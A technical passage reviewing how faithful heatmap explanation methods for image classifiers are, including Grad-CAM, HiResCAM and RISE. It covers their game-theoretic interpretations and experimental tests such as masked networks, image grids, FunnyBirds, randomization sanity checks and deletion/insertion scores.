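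Consider a network without global average pooling, in which a single linear layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. Suppose it has one feature map $A$, and the class has the weights $W$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Apart from the constant, the score is 2 × 3 = 6, all from the top left cell. The bottom right cell is just as active, but its weight is 0, so its activation doesn't affect the score.

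In a linear layer, the gradient for a cell is simply its weight. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average:

$$L = 0.5 A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap shows two cells as equally important, although one of them has no effect on the classifier's score. Draelos and Carin (2020) explain in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that a single weight can brighten, dim or invert a feature map but can't change its pattern. If the bottom right weight were −1, that cell would lower the score by 3, yet both cells would still get the same positive value, 0.75.

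Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and their errors may partly cancel, but nothing in the formula ensures this. In two chest CT examples from Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had used the heart and body wall to detect lung abnormalities. Their own method, HiResCAM, highlighted the lungs for the same network and scans. Taimeskhanov and colleagues later showed, with a theorem and an experiment, that Grad-CAM can highlight a part of the image that the network cannot use.

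### HiResCAM divides the score exactly

HiResCAM leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \, A_{ij}^k$$

For a network that ends in one linear layer, the proof that this divides the score takes two lines. The score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_{ij}^{k,c} A_{ij}^k$$

so the gradient for each cell is its weight $w_{ij}^{k,c}$, and therefore

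$$\sum_{i,j} H_c(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_{ij}^{k,c} A_{ij}^k = S_c - b_c$$

In the example, HiResCAM gives 6 in the top left and 0 everywhere else. The constant $b_c$ doesn't belong to any cell and is the same for every image. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero when they introduced CAM, but Draelos and Carin point out that this was unnecessary because the constant doesn't affect the heatmap.

The linear layer determines each value in the heatmap as well as the total. Setting all the feature maps to zero at cell $(i,j)$ lowers the score by exactly $H_c(i,j)$, and doing this at several cells lowers it by the sum of their values. $H_c$ is the only heatmap with this property. This proves more than a correct total would, since a heatmap could have the correct total with its values in the wrong cells.

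This result depends on treating zero as the absence of a feature. If a blank wall produced a value of 1 in the feature map above, one could argue that the top left cell contributes 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 rather than 6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that every method of this kind measures importance relative to a chosen baseline, and recommends that researchers report their choice.

Draelos and Carin also measured how far Grad-CAM departs from the exact division in trained networks. In a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, they replaced the global average pooling with another convolutional layer and ended each network with a single linear layer. They trained both on PASCAL VOC photographs. For each of the 20 classes, they calculated the average L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the heatmap and the exact division. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for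 sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet variant.

HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class by construction, because HiResCAM is the exact division for these networks. Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging changes heatmaps in trained networks, not just in invented examples. They don't measure how often the hottest spot moves to the wrong place, since many small differences can add up to the same distance as one large one.

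### Where the methods agree

Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would otherwise have produced identical heatmaps. With this pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so HiResCAM's separate weights all equal Grad-CAM's average, and both methods give the CAM heatmap. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore causes no error at the layer directly before the pooling in a standard ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet. Switching to HiResCAM at that layer of a ResNet-50 doesn't change the heatmap, and if the heatmap highlights the background instead of the object, averaging is not the reason.

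### What remains unproved

The proof doesn't cover networks such as VGG, which have several layers after the last feature maps. A small example shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be two cells that each respond to a wheel, and let the later layers compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b), \qquad S = 1 - h$$

With both wheels present, $a = b = 1$, so $h = 0$ and the score is 1. A small change in either cell leaves $h$ at 0, so the gradients are zero and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce empty heatmaps. Yet setting both cells to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

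Draelos and Carin acknowledge that HiResCAM has no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers or for earlier layers of any network. For sensitive applications, they recommend either CAM with a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, or HiResCAM with any network that ends in one linear layer, because both combinations have a guarantee.

Cai proves that HiResCAM's cell values are Shapley values once the layers after the feature maps are replaced by their linear approximation at the current image. A cell's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that cell is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the cells one by one. In a linear function, a cell adds the same amount whichever other cells are present, so this average equals gradient times activation, summed over the channels.

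The theorem is correct, but it applies to the approximation, not the network. In the two-wheel example, whichever wheel is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, so each wheel's true Shapley value is 1/2, but HiResCAM gives both wheels 0. With a single linear layer, the approximation is exact, and Cai's theorem agrees with the proof above.

Dividing up a class score also causes a problem, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as the earlier tyre example showed. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used this to alter a VGG-19 network. They summed the values in the top left cell of the last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. The altered network gave each image the same probabilities as before, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps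 now highlighted the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

Further training wouldn't undo the alteration, because the training error depends only on the probabilities. HiResCAM would also be affected, since it would divide the new score just as exactly and assign the added amount to the top left cell, where it came from. An exact division therefore shows how this network computed the score, but part of that score may have no influence on the network's answer.

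Heatmaps for the probability didn't change when Lerma and Lucas altered the network, because any amount added equally to all the class scores cancels out of the probability's gradient. But this gradient vanishes when the classifier is nearly certain. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 classified a photograph as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The score heatmap highlighted the animal, but the probability heatmap didn't.

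These results apply only to the last feature maps, and none of them shows which pixels gave a cell its value. Even where HiResCAM is exact, upsampling it onto the photograph assumes that each cell's value came from the pixels at the same position, which the proof doesn't establish.

### What a RISE value means

Proofs about RISE don't depend on how the network ends. Let $f$ be the classifier's output for a randomly masked image, and suppose each cell stays visible with probability $p$. The average output over all masks is then a mixture of the average with cell $\lambda$ kept and the average with it hidden, in the proportions $p$ and $1-p$. Subtracting this mixture from the RISE value, which is the average with the cell kept, proves the identity behind the correction by Hatakeyama and colleagues:

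$$S(\lambda) - \mathbb{E}[f] = (1-p) \big( \mathbb{E}[f \mid \lambda \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \lambda \text{ hidden}] \big)$$

A linear classifier shows what the constant $\mathbb{E}[f]$ does to the numbers. If the output is $b + \sum_\mu w_\mu m_\mu$, where $m_\mu$ is 1 when cell $\mu$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the masks hide cells independently, then

$$S(\lambda) = \Big( b + p \sum_\mu w_\mu \Big) + (1-p) \, w_\lambda$$

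If four cells contribute 4, 0, −2 and 2, with $b = 0$ and $p = 1/2$, the constant is 2 and the RISE values are 4, 2, 1 and 3. The cell that lowers the output has a positive value, and the cell that has no effect has a value twice as high. Only the differences between cells are meaningful, and here they are half the differences between the true contributions. With $p = 0.9$, they would be a tenth of those differences. A value of 3 in one heatmap therefore can't be compared with a value of 3 in another unless both constants are known.

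### RISE and the Banzhaf value

If the masks hide cells independently, the difference in the brackets has a name in game theory. Hiding or showing one cell then has no bearing on what happens to the others, so both averages run over the same combinations of other cells. At $p = 1/2$ all the combinations are equally likely, and the difference equals

$$\psi_\lambda = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{T} \big( f(T \cup \{\lambda\}) - f(T) \big)$$

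where $d$ is the number of cells and $T$ runs over every set of visible cells that leaves out $\lambda$. This is the Banzhaf value, which grew out of an index of voters' power. It measures how much a player adds to a group on average, when all groups of the other players are equally likely. At $p = 1/2$, a RISE value is the average output plus half the Banzhaf value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, noticed the connection and point out that RISE averages over the groups that include the player but leaves out the groups that don't.

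The Banzhaf value, and therefore RISE, can understate the importance of cells whose evidence is redundant. Suppose an object fills ten cells, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A cell makes a difference only if the other nine are hidden, which happens in one of 512 combinations. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 0.8/512, or about 0.0016, and RISE scores it only 0.0008 above the average output. Its Shapley value would be 0.08, because each cell is revealed first among the ten in a tenth of all orders.

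In the earlier calculation with 4,000 masks, RISE's formula added an error of about 0.014, which is roughly 18 times the signal here. The photograph of several goldfish, for which Brunke and colleagues couldn't get stable heatmaps, is plausibly a similar case. Using more masks reduces the error, but each additional redundant cell halves the signal.

The masks that people actually use meet these conditions only in part. The coin flips of Petsiuk and colleagues are independent, but after interpolation neighbouring pixels usually depend on the same ones, and many pixels are only partly hidden. One part of the result survives in a more general form:

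$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, M(\lambda))}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

The covariance measures how strongly the output and the pixel's visibility vary together. The heatmap still has a constant offset, but the Banzhaf interpretation no longer holds exactly for pixels.

### Hiding cells in other ways

Covert and colleagues' framework for 26 explanation methods clarifies how RISE relates to other methods. It describes each method by three choices: how it removes parts of the input, which model output it measures, and how it combines the effects of many removals into one number for each part. Sliding-patch occlusion, LIME for images and RISE all measure the classifier's prediction and replace what they hide with fixed values, but they differ mainly in how they combine the effects.

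The choice of summary can matter a great deal. Suppose three cells contain wheels. One classifier gives a probability of 0.9 when any wheel is visible, another only when all three are, and both give 0.1 otherwise. The table shows what each summary gives for one wheel cell.

| Summary | Any one wheel is enough | All three are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: hide only this cell | 0 | 0.8 |
| RISE at $p = 1/2$, minus the average output | 0.1 | 0.1 |
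| Banzhaf value | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.27 | 0.27 |

As in the earlier example with two wheels, occlusion misses redundant evidence and RISE can't distinguish the two classifiers. The Banzhaf and Shapley values can't either.

LIME can reproduce several of these summaries, as Covert and colleagues prove, depending on how much each masked image counts in its linear fit. If only the complete image and the images with one hidden cell count, the coefficients are the occlusion values. If all masks count equally and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, they are the Banzhaf values. To get Shapley values, a mask with $s$ of $d$ cells visible must have the weight

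$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s} \, s \, (d-s)}$$

With four cells, a mask that shows one or three of them counts twice as much as a mask that shows two. The weight is infinite for the complete and the fully hidden image, so the fit has to match the outputs for both exactly. Shapley values therefore add up to the difference between those two outputs, while Banzhaf values generally don't. In the table, the three Shapley values add up to 0.8 and the three Banzhaf values to 0.6.

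Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, partly because of this total, but they accept that the best choice can depend on the use. The total matters little when a program rescales the heatmap before displaying it. The methods' different weighting of masked images matters more in practice. Shapley values give the same overall weight to every number of visible cells, so nearly complete images count too. On a 7-by-7 grid where each cell has a 50% chance of being shown, about 95% of RISE's masks show between 18 and 31 of the 49 cells. RISE therefore describes how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing, which may differ from how it behaves on the whole picture.

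For a linear function, occlusion, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value all give a cell's own contribution. HiResCAM does too in a network with one final linear layer, if one removes cells from the feature maps instead of pixels from the image. The methods give different results only when the effect of one cell depends on another, which is nearly always the case for the function that maps pixels to the class score.

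How to remove a region is a separate dispute. Covert and colleagues prove that if the outputs for partly hidden images are to obey the laws of probability, only one way of removing a region is consistent with a given distribution of images. One has to average the classifier's output over everything the hidden region might contain, given what is still visible:

$$F(x_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_T, X_{\bar T}) \mid X_T = x_T \right]$$

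Here $x_T$ is the visible part of the image and $X_{\bar T}$ is the unknown rest. RISE instead fills the hidden region with a constant, so its values combine the effect of losing information with the classifier's reaction to flat patches.

The consistent way of removing regions, which fills them to match the visible part, has a serious drawback for anyone looking for shortcuts because it can credit a region the classifier never uses. Suppose a classifier uses only wheels and ignores smoke, but smoke in a photograph usually means that there is a train with wheels. If the wheels are hidden and the smoke is visible, most plausible fillings contain wheels, so the average output rises and the smoke gets credit. A constant fill avoids this error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that filling a region to match the visible part gives the same result as filling it without regard to that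 part only when the features are independent, which the regions of a photograph hardly ever are.

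## Experiments on classifiers whose evidence is known

The proofs show which errors a heatmap's formula allows, but not how much those errors matter in practice. To find out, researchers build or alter a classifier so that they know in advance what evidence it can use, then check whether the heatmap matches. They may cut some of the network's connections, train it on drawings with removable parts, or replace its trained weights with random numbers.

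The main limitation of this design is that altered networks may not behave like ordinary ones. A failure on an altered network shows that the method can fail, but not how often it fails in normal use.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues start with a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling step and one linear layer with a separate weight for every remaining cell. They set the linear weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, so the network can't use that half of the image, apart from a narrow strip at the border. They draw the filter values and all other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. For more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell $(i,j)$ then satisfies

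$$\mathbb{E}[L(i,j)] \geq \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \|m\|_2$$

The grid has $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after. $m$ is the patch of the image that the filters read at a given cell, and $\|m\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and is the same whether or not the network can use the cell.

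The expected value is positive because of the final ReLU. Each feature map's weight is an average of random numbers that are as likely to be negative as positive, so a cell's expected value before the ReLU is zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. In any one random network, an unseen cell therefore has about an even chance of being bright, as does a cell the network can use. The theorem means that Grad-CAM treats the two halves alike, not that the whole unseen half lights up.

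The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a realistic one. They removed the last max-pooling step from VGG-16, which leaves a 14 by 14 grid of cells, and fixed the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer at zero. The top five rows stay connected, and their receptive fields reach far down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output.

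After training on ImageNet, this network's top five answers included the correct label for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. Its top answer was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. The researchers think the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one of them in the unseen part. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For the second, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them. The table gives the average share of each heatmap's magnitude that fell in the unseen part.

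| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Magnitude is the square root of the sum of squared values, so a heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49% rather than 24%. Grad-CAM scores less than half of that. Most of its heat lies in the part of the image that the network can use, but some falls on an animal that has no effect on the answer. The error varies a lot across the joined photographs, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points. If anything, the measure understates the error, because the disconnected cells also produce heat just above the bottom 54 rows, where it isn't counted.

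The methods fail because they multiply each whole feature map by a single number. The convolutional layers still respond to the lower animal, and the weight a feature map gets from the upper animal applies to both. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure real changes in the output, but they also apply the resulting weight to all 196 cells. Eigen-CAM's formula uses nothing after the feature maps, so it can't take the cut into account, and the method does no better than a uniform heatmap.

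### Which pixels a cell depends on

HiResCAM's perfect score follows from its formula, since the gradient is zero in every disconnected cell. But its upsampled heatmap is always blank over the bottom 61% of the image, and only the bottom 24% can't affect the score. The 37% in between can affect it through cells higher up, but upsampling puts those cells' values higher up too, so HiResCAM can never highlight this area. Much of it may matter little, since a pixel's influence usually fades towards the edge of a receptive field, but the heatmap can't show whether it matters.

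Zhang and Günther found the same mismatch in unaltered networks using the test described earlier, which relies on their method FAME (published in May 2026). Cells in a 34-layer face recognition network depended mainly on the pixels beneath them, but cells in 50-layer and 101-layer networks depended on larger areas, shifted towards the middle of the face.

Zhang and Günther blur the recorded pixel changes before displaying them, which makes each area look larger than it is. The blur's standard deviation is 7.7 pixels, about a quarter of the width of a cell in a 224-pixel photograph, so the blur is too small to explain why some cells in ResNet-101 seemed to depend on much of a bear's body. But the printed comparison of network depths uses only one face in profile, so it shows that the shift can happen but not how quickly it grows with depth.

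HiResCAM uses the same upsampling as Grad-CAM, so it also has this problem. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and Günther found that both methods had the same average overlap with the object, 23.38% at the middle of three thresholds. This is expected when both methods are applied directly before global average pooling.

### Grids of photographs

Another way to control the evidence is to join several photographs into a grid and explain the class of one of them. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) built 2 × 2 grids from ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They measured the fraction of a heatmap's positive values that fell in the quarter showing the explained class. An ideal heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its values evenly scores 0.25.

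In an ordinary network, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the heatmap is wrong. One grid contained two breeds of dog, and features of one dog raised the network's score for the other breed. A heatmap that highlighted both dogs could therefore be faithful.

To rule this out, Rao and colleagues passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each quarter its own output layer. Nothing outside a quarter could then affect the class score computed from it. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right quarters, to see whether a method would highlight any object of that class or only the one the network had used. They made 2,000 heatmaps per method with VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

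At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted both copies, and all four scored lower than on the ordinary grids. LayerCAM avoided this error. Suppose a feature map has a gradient of 4 in every cell of the top left quarter and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 1 and multiplies every cell by that average. If the two copies activate the feature map equally and the other photographs don't activate it at all, Grad-CAM assigns half of the heat to the copy that has no influence. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which is 0 throughout that copy, so it assigns no heat there.

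Rao and colleagues concede that typical networks don't resemble this constructed setting. In an unaltered ResNet-152, global average pooling would let both copies raise the score, so it would be correct for Grad-CAM to highlight both. They also tried a milder version, in which the photographs share the convolutional layers and only the pooling is separate for each quarter. The results were similar, but this version still has a separate output for each quarter, unlike a standard ResNet.

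Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's success on ordinary grids comes from the layer it is applied to, not from its formula. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are usually applied to the pixels, where they did poorly. When applied to the last convolutional layer, they located the correct quarter of the grid about as well as Grad-CAM. In all seven networks, Grad-CAM itself did poorly except near the last layer. Explaining only the end of a network is an easier task, and a good score there doesn't show that a method can trace evidence back to the pixels.

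RISE performed poorly on both the ordinary and the separated grids. On the separated grids, its heatmaps located the correct photograph well in about half of the cases and were noisy in the rest. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the random masks, because a pixel outside the correct quarter gets the same credit as pixels inside it that happen to share its masks. These errors should average out with enough masks, but Rao and colleagues used only 1,000, while Petsiuk and colleagues had used 4,000 to 8,000.

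The measure may also be unfair to RISE, whose values include the average output over all masks. Suppose the correct quarter scores 0.6 and the other three each score 0.5 because they have no effect on the output. The heatmap ranks every pixel correctly, but its grid score is only 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.29. An experimenter has to subtract the average output before computing the score to avoid this.

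Some tests have given RISE even fewer masks. *B-cos Networks* (2022) compared methods including Grad-CAM and RISE on 500 three-by-three grids of photographs. RISE used 500 masks with a keep probability of 0.1, so each pixel was visible in only about 50 of them. Sampling error alone could therefore produce a poor result.

### Birds with removable parts

Grids can test whether a heatmap highlights the right photograph, but not the right part of an object. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) therefore uses computer-drawn images of 50 imaginary bird species. Each species has a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

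The researchers can redraw any bird without its beak or tail and record how much the class score falls. Removing a part this way takes away information without producing an unfamiliar image, because the training set already includes birds with missing parts. The training labels for these birds give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. Hiding the beak with a grey patch would instead add a shape absent from the training images.

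Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of network and explanation method in three ways. Completeness covers whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species and whether removing them changes the answer, with a deduction for highlighting parts or background objects that don't matter. Contrastivity tests whether heatmaps for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each. Correctness compares the order of the parts in the heatmap with the order of their measured effects:

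$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar\rho}{2}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the rank correlation averaged over the test images. A method that orders the parts at random scores about 0.5. If a heatmap swaps the two most important of the five parts and ranks the rest correctly, the correlation is 0.9 and the score for that image is 0.95.

Grad-CAM and RISE tended to be less complete than methods with finer heatmaps. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps work poorly for small parts. A cell that covers both the beak and the eyes can't show which of them the network used. Every method they tested was weak on correctness. The heatmaps often highlighted the important regions but didn't reliably rank them, so a beak that appears brighter than the tail didn't necessarily matter more to the network.

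The results also depended on the network. The methods that work on any network scored consistently better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and the ranking of some methods, including RISE, changed between networks. For Grad-CAM, one might expect the opposite from the proofs, because its division of the score among the last cells is exact for ResNet-50 and only approximate for VGG-16. An exact division among cells evidently doesn't guarantee a good account of a bird's parts.

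The measured effects aren't a perfect reference. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, which assumes the parts act separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one may hardly change the score, and the evaluation will penalize a heatmap that highlights both. The images are also simpler than photographs. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these distractions and the results hardly changed.

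### Replacing trained weights with random ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing about its classes. If its heatmap looks like the trained network's, the heatmap can't be showing what the network learned in training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test that researchers still use. Conversely, heatmaps can change while the predictions stay the same, as *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes.

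Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random values, one block at a time from the output to the input. After each replacement, they made new heatmaps and compared them with the originals. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

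Grad-CAM passed because its heatmaps changed, as expected from its formula. Inception v3 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so randomizing that layer replaces the weight of every feature map. In the earlier train example, the chimney map's weight might change from 2 to −0.3 and the tyre map's from −1 to 0.8, which would move the heatmap's highlight from the chimney to the tyres.

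Guided Grad-CAM failed because its pictures hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation, which supplies their fine detail, also failed, and a change in the coarse heatmap behind that detail is probably hard to notice.

A small calculation by Adebayo and colleagues shows how edges can appear without any training. Take a network with one random 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

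$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q \,\in\, \{-1,0,1\}} w_{pq} \, a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU passes its input on and 0 elsewhere. In a flat area of the image, $a$ is the same at all nine positions around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. The picture then shows the outlines of the object, and a reader can easily mistake them for the evidence behind the classification.

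In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for these networks were more disconnected than those for a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Grad-CAM did not clearly pass on every measure. By structural similarity, which compares the local patterns of two pictures, its heatmaps from the randomized Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Passing is also weak evidence of accuracy. Grad-CAM depends on the network's weights, but it still highlighted the animal that the masked VGG-16 couldn't use.

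### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond to it. The two heatmaps would then be similar even if the method were sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs often have one centred object and could cause the same problem.

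They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something prominent. For one task they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and used only the espresso as the label. A ResNet-18 learned this task with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation passed this test in the printed examples, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one.

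Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should use a heatmap that doesn't depend on the network, but they object that a carefully designed test may be so easy that it fails to separate good methods from bad ones. They tested only the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, so their results don't directly answer the criticism of Guided Grad-CAM. With ordinary photographs, a guided picture can still look convincing whether or not the network has learned anything.

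Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They point out that noise does extremely well. For two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero as well. A method that drew random dots would pass easily, and a noisy method can outscore a cleaner one for no better reason.

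They also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it. When they randomized everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, the lake and the grass in their example stayed dark in the heatmaps, while a face and the outline of a fish remained visible.

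Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group raises the neuron's value, the chance that the weak group raises it by more is at most about 3%. This may help explain why Grad-CAM's heatmaps kept a high structural similarity, since a random mixture of feature maps is still brightest where many of them are active and dark where none are.

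Randomizing a single layer may hardly change the output of a network with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after randomizing one late layer were clearly correlated. A heatmap that changed completely after this randomization would therefore have misrepresented the network.

Binder and colleagues agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing the weights should affect the heatmap. They recommend using the test only to check whether the heatmap changes at all, not to compare methods that pass. They add that randomization produces a network so unlike a trained one that it is unclear which practical property a finer score would measure.

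Noise matters especially for methods like RISE, whose heatmaps vary between runs even if the network stays the same. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the test to a masking method with 1,000 masks. When the layers were randomized cumulatively from the top, the rank correlations with the original heatmap were between −0.10 and 0.28. These low values probably reflect the changed weights rather than sampling noise, because randomizing the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92, which would be very unlikely if noise dominated the heatmaps. The correlation of 0.92 means either that the fourth layer had little effect on the output for that image or that the heatmaps didn't reflect its effect.

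## Tests that remove or restore pixels

Removal tests alter the image and leave the classifier unchanged. If the highlighted pixels matter, hiding them should lower the class probability quickly, and restoring them to an otherwise hidden image should raise it quickly. These tests don't require a special network or hand-drawn object outlines. However, hidden pixels have to be replaced with something, and the classifier reacts to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original pixels.

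### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores together with RISE. They objected to judging heatmaps against human-drawn boxes, because a faithful heatmap scores poorly whenever the classifier uses the background.

The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Run the original image through the classifier and record the class probability.
2. Set a fixed number of the hottest remaining pixels to zero and run the image again.
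3. Repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

Insertion works the other way round. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, hottest first. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. With $n$ equal steps and probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_n$, the area is

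$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{i-1} + p_i}{2}$$

In the earlier four-cell image, cells a and b contain wheels. Suppose a heatmap ranks a first and b second. If the classifier needs only one wheel, the probabilities during deletion are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 0.40. The table compares this score with the average over all possible orders, for this classifier and for one that needs both wheels. In this example, a hidden cell counts as absent in both tests.

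| What the classifier needs | Deletion, wheels first | Deletion, random order | Insertion, wheels first | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| a and b | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

No order can beat "wheels first" on either classifier. But a random order gets a deletion score of 0.33 on the classifier that needs both wheels, which is better than the 0.40 that the best possible order gets on the other classifier. Comparing scores across classifiers is therefore of little use without knowing what a random order would score on each.

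If both tests use the same fill, deleting pixels from hottest to coldest produces the same images as inserting them from coldest to hottest, only in reverse. The deletion score of any order is therefore the insertion score of the reversed order. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the two random columns are equal.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image as the starting canvas for insertion and a constant value for deleted pixels. When pixels are restored to a plain canvas, the sharp edge of the restored region can mislead the classifier. An oval region may look like a balloon, for example. A blurred canvas avoids these sharp edges, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method. They found blurring too weak for deletion because a good classifier can often guess the missing detail from the surroundings and from what remains after blurring.

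Their results on ImageNet from 2018 were:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Sliding patch | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

RISE had the best score in every column, but it used 8,000 masked images on ResNet-50 while LIME used 1,000, so the comparison favours RISE somewhat. The comparison did not include a random pixel order, so it is unclear how much of an insertion score such as 0.7267 comes from the heatmap and how much from the blurred starting image.

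ResNet-50 has better insertion scores than VGG-16, but all four of its deletion scores are worse. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless say that the scores are better for ResNet-50, and find this unsurprising because it is the more accurate network. VGG-16's probabilities may fall sooner whichever pixels one removes, in which case the difference in deletion scores would not reflect the quality of the heatmaps.

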